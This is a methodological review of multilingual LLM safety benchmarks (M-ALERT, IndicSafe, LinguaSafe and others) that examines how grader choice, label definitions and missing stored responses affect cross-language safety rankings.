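Besides MultiJail and XSafety, three newer benchmarks compare models across languages. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) introduced M-ALERT, which covers five European languages. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 languages, including English and Malay. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) covers 12 South Asian languages.

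| Benchmark | Main grader | Access to the grader | Human and other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | GPT-4 | Until October 23, 2026 | People, in a pilot, reading translations |
| XSafety | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Until October 23, 2026 | People, in eight of ten languages; three other judges |
| M-ALERT | Llama Guard 3 8B | Downloadable weights | People and GPT-4o, on 100 prompts |
| LinguaSafe | A refusal filter, then OpenAI's moderation service and open guard models | Downloadable guards; the model behind the hosted service can change | People, on the prompts' severity labels |
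| IndicSafe | GPT-4o | Until January 14, 2027 | People, on 3,000 responses in 12 languages |

Only M-ALERT's main grader consists entirely of fixed, downloadable weights. PolygloToxicityPrompts is the hardest to reproduce, because its scores come from Perspective API, which closes at the end of 2026.

For checking a ranking, access to the stored responses matters more than access to the original grader. Friedrich and colleagues say they are releasing their models' outputs along with the prompts and software. Ning and colleagues announce a dataset and code, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri link to a dataset of prompts and promise full examples of responses in supplementary material, but neither group promises every response. A reader should open the files before planning a test, since a repository can hold less than the paper describes.

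XSafety is unusual because its published human labels let readers check part of its language ranking without regrading anything. As described earlier, those labels support the ranking for LLaMA-2 much better than the one for ChatGPT.

### M-ALERT

Friedrich and colleagues made M-ALERT by machine-translating ALERT, an English benchmark. M-ALERT has about 15,000 prompts in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They tested 39 models on it (the paper also gives the number as 40), ten of them in detail. Llama Guard 3 8B labelled the responses, which were up to 200 tokens (word pieces) long. The table gives the percentage it labelled safe.

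| Model | Average of five languages | Least safe language | Safest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.0 | 98.9 (English) | 99.2 (Italian) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7 | 97.2 (English) | 99.4 (French) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.9 | 97.5 (Italian) | 98.2 (German) |
| GPT-4o | 97.8 | 96.8 (German) | 98.3 (Spanish) |
| QwQ-32B | 97.8 | 97.1 (German) | 98.3 (French) |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.7 | 95.5 (Italian) | 97.8 (English) |
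| Mistral Small | 95.9 | 93.5 (English) | 96.9 (Spanish) |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 95.0 | 93.7 (Italian) | 95.8 (German) |
| Command R | 87.6 | 85.0 (Spanish) | 91.8 (English) |
| Aya 23 8B | 66.1 | 63.4 (Italian) | 68.8 (English) |

Aya 23 and Command R would probably stay at the bottom with any reasonable grader. The other eight models are within about four points of each other, and GPT-4o and QwQ have the same average to two decimal places. Llama 3.1's second place warrants particular caution because the grader is also a Llama model, which Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge could misrepresent the safety of Llama models.

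For eight of the ten models, the safest and least safe languages are at most 3.4 points apart. Languages that close have often changed order under a different grader, so the data don't establish which language is safest for these models.

The claim most sensitive to small differences is that none of the ten models is safe in every language. Friedrich and colleagues call a model safe in a language if at least 99% of its responses are safe. Gemma 2 falls short of that threshold by 0.04 percentage points in German and 0.13 in English.

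The published scores imply that the overall score weights 32 harm categories equally, so one response in a small category can move it by about 0.03 points. In German, Llama Guard seems to have labelled one Gemma response unsafe in the tobacco category and one in the radioactive weapons category. Changing just these two labels to safe would raise Gemma's German score to 99.01%.

In English, propaganda accounts for 1.09 of the 1.13 points that Gemma loses. Llama Guard flagged 34.8% of Gemma's English propaganda responses, and if it had passed one in eight of those, Gemma's English score would have reached 99%. Without the propaganda category, Gemma would score above 99.7% in every language. According to Friedrich and colleagues, the grader in the original ALERT study had no separate rule against propaganda. The claim that no model is safe everywhere therefore depends on which harms the grader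 lists as well as how accurate it is.

Some gaps within the propaganda category are much larger. For example, Llama 3.1 scored 55% in English and 97% in German. Friedrich and colleagues read examples and found both the translations and the labels accurate, so the model probably behaves differently in the two languages.

In the published example, the safety label depends on how the grader defines harm. Asked in English for a fake news article about Donald Trump, Llama 3.1 wrote one in which he declares himself the greatest burger connoisseur of all time. Llama Guard labelled this unsafe, but a grader more tolerant of obvious satire might not. The model refused the German prompt, which asks for a "gefälschten Artikel" (a forged article) and may sound more like a request to deceive someone.

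The human check is too coarse to settle differences of a point or two. On a random subset based on 100 prompts, Llama Guard's macro F1 against human labels was 84%. Macro F1 averages a grader's scores for identifying safe responses and unsafe ones, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it. Friedrich and colleagues report one figure for all languages and say that Llama Guard sometimes missed unsafe responses. GPT-4o's labels matched Llama Guard's about 90% of the time on the same subset, also averaged over languages.

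Grading errors also affect M-ALERT's measure of consistency, which is the share of prompts that get the same label in all five languages. QwQ scores only 89.4% on this measure, although about 98% of its responses are safe. If a model behaved identically in every language and the grader mislabelled a random 2% of its responses, all five labels would match on only about 90% of prompts, since 0.98⁵ is 0.904. The models' responses were also generated with some randomness, so asking the same English question several times would produce some mismatches too. Repeating the English run would show how many of the mismatches come from the language.

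M-ALERT is still the best of these benchmarks for regrading, if the released outputs are complete. Rerunning it from scratch would be harder. Eight of the ten models have downloadable weights, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are hosted. The team used three translation systems and picked the best translation for each prompt, but the paper prints "X%" in place of each system's share.

### IndicSafe

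Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages. A quarter of the prompts are harmless controls. Ten models each answered all 6,000 translated prompts, and GPT-4o labelled the 60,000 responses safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. The table gives percentages across all languages and leaves out the ambiguous responses.

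| Model | Safe | Refusal | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7 | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 | 78.7 | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 27.1 | 2.6 |
| Command A | 59.2 | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5 | 16.1 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.9 | 22.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Command R | 33.8 | 11.2 | 33.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.9 | 35.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 4.6 | 16.0 | 49.5 |

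The models' order depends on whether they are ranked by safe rate or unsafe rate. Five models have safe rates between 56% and 60%, but their unsafe rates range from 2.6% to 20.7%. GPT-4o mini is fifth best by safe rate and seventh by unsafe rate. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.78.

The safe rate is especially hard to interpret because the judge's prompt, which the paper prints, allows a refusal to get either of two labels. The prompt defines a safe response as one that is correct, harmless or "contains an appropriate refusal", but it also has a separate label for clear refusals. In the published examples, a Kannada reply that discourages burning down a house is labelled safe, while one that declines to explain shoplifting is labelled a refusal. Another judge could label the refusals differently and change the ranking, even if it agreed about every harmful response.

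The same prompt counts factually incorrect responses as unsafe. Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 7B are small, older models that probably know less and write worse in these languages, so some of their responses marked unsafe may be wrong rather than dangerous. Their gap of more than 44 points to Grok-3 should remain under another judge that uses the same definition, but it could shrink a good deal under a guard model that checks only for harm.

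IndicSafe has the most thorough human check of the three newer benchmarks. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 responses, 5% of the total, spread over models, languages and harm types. Their average kappa with GPT-4o was 0.64 across harm types and 0.63 across languages, ranging from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.67, so much of the disagreement probably arises because the labels are hard to apply.

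In a separate analysis of 400 responses, GPT-4o, the judge, labelled 33 unsafe responses safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe. If these 400 were typical, about 23% of all responses were unsafe instead of the reported 18.7%, and the judge caught only about 64% of them. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri say that the judge missed harmful responses in languages with fewer resources, but they don't give error rates by language, which a reader would need to correct the ranking.

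The paper's best-known result is that all 12 languages received the same label for only 12.8% of prompts. The paper describes this as identical prompts getting different judgments in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. That makes the disagreement sound larger than it is, because a prompt counts as a disagreement even if only one language's label differs. If each language independently matched a prompt's usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would match on only about 12% of prompts.

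Grading errors alone could also lower the figure substantially. If errors were independent and occurred at the observed rate of 12% (48 of 400 responses), a model that never changed its behaviour would have 12 matching labels on only about 22% of prompts (0.88¹² ≈ 0.216). Real errors probably cluster on difficult prompts, which would leave more prompts in full agreement. Some of the disagreement surely comes from the models, but we can't tell how much from the 12.8%.

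Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more ambiguous responses and refusals than other languages. This may be partly because responses were limited to 200 tokens. Many models split these scripts into more tokens than they need for English, so a reply can reach the limit earlier. In one published Kannada example, the judge labelled a reply ambiguous because it was incomplete. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's tokenisation test checked whether two other language models could read the prompts, not whether replies were cut off. A rerun with a longer limit would be a simple way to test this.

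Reproducing the exact numbers requires the stored responses and GPT-4o. The paper gives the judge's prompt and temperature but no snapshot date, so even before GPT-4o is retired, a reader can't be sure of using the same version.

### LinguaSafe

Ning and colleagues use two kinds of test. In one, the model answers multiple-choice questions about which content is harmful, and a program can score the answers without a grader. This test can be reproduced as long as the model is available.

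The other test uses several graders to assess the model's replies to users. Keyword matching and a small language model first check whether a reply is a refusal. If the model doesn't refuse a harmful prompt, OpenAI's omni-moderation-latest and open guard models grade the reply. A change in OpenAI's model would affect only the grades of replies not classified as refusals, so it could change more grades for a model that rarely refuses.

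The results are vulnerability scores, where lower is safer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the best score in eight of the 12 languages, often by a wide margin. In Thai it scores 5.9, and the next best model, GPT-4o, scores 18.6. But in Bengali, Qwen2.5 7B (23.4), Claude (24.0) and GPT-4o (24.5) are within about a point of each other, so their order means little.

Ning and colleagues emphasise that safety varies even between languages with similar amounts of web text. They class both Thai and Hungarian as medium-resource, but Claude scores 5.9 in one and 28.3 in the other. Small grading errors are unlikely to explain a 22-point gap, but the prompts could explain part of it, because LinguaSafe combines translated prompts with material collected separately in each language. The Hungarian prompts may be harder to refuse.

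The team also used the guard models Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge to select harmful material when it collected the prompts. If those guards miss a kind of harm in Malay, the Malay prompts will contain less of it, and regrading can't correct that. Translation quality also varies by language. After a language model corrected the translations, people found errors in 12% of sampled Bengali prompts and 3% of Malay ones, although human reviewers could fix more afterwards.

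### How often researchers check their judges

A wider survey suggests that many multilingual studies would be hard to trust in the languages where a judge is weakest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, as of November 14, 2025, and found 650 papers that mention LLM judges. Adding terms such as "multilingual" or "low-resource" left 49. After reading those, the reviewers kept the 33 in which a language model evaluates outputs.

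Of these 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight made no direct check. The comparisons often left out many of the languages being graded. For example, one study built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human judgments only in English. Three of the eight unchecked judges graded low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá.

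The papers also used a narrow range of judges. Twenty-six used GPT models, and 15 relied on a single model family.

Only four of the 33 papers concern safety or toxicity. Three of those used an automatic judge to grade replies to hate speech, and none of the three compared the judge's grades with human grades. Four papers are too few to estimate a general rate for safety research, but nothing in them suggests that safety researchers are more careful than others.

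The search also missed relevant work. XSafety, which appeared in an ACL publication in 2024 and used ChatGPT as its judge, isn't among the 33, probably because its title and abstract lack the right keywords. For the same reason, the search could miss papers that name a particular language without calling it low-resource. The reviewers acknowledge this and that they didn't search other archives.

They make four recommendations:

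- Validate the judge in every language in which it will grade.
- Keep people involved, at least on a sample, and report who they were and how well they know the language.
- Use an established measure instead of, or beside, the judge where one works as well.
- Consider cultural and subject knowledge separately from language ability.

One checklist for authors and peer reviewers asks for confidence estimates in each language and results from more than one judge. The per-language estimates matter most for a safety ranking, because uneven errors can reorder the languages. Checking a judge against established measures is harder, since few of them can determine whether an answer is harmful. LinguaSafe's multiple-choice test needs no judge, but it tests whether a model recognises harmful content, which is a different skill from refusing to produce it.

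### What to do with one published ranking

The right response to a published ranking depends mainly on whether the stored responses exist and how large the relevant gap is.

1. Regrade it if the responses are public. A random set of 500 prompts, graded in every language and for every model of interest, is usually enough to start. At unsafe rates of 10% and 15%, the difference between two languages then has a standard deviation of about two points. The earlier advice on choosing graders and labelling samples applies here too. M-ALERT is a good candidate. Its harm categories vary in size, so the sample should cover each one, and the reader should report results with and without propaganda.

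2. Rerun it if only the prompts are public and the models still work. Fix the response length and the rule for invalid replies first, and save everything. If the original grader is also available, use it alongside a new one. A different order under the original grader points to changed responses or chance, while a disagreement between the two graders on the new responses points to the labels. IndicSafe suits this approach, at least for its models with downloadable weights.

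3. Trust only the large gaps if neither is possible. Going by the earlier comparisons, that means at least five points between languages and more than ten between models, or more than 15 if the researchers could reasonably have chosen a different kind of grader. Check that all the languages had equivalent prompts and the same grading rules, and that the paper compared the grader with people in the languages concerned. IndicSafe's gap between Grok-3 and Command R passes this test, and the order of GPT-4o and QwQ on M-ALERT does not.

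4. Set it aside if the gap is small and no one can regrade or rerun it. A large gap isn't enough either if each language had a different, unchecked grader, if most of the replies in a language were invalid, or if the grader doesn't support the language and no speaker has checked its labels. The prompts may still be useful for a new comparison.
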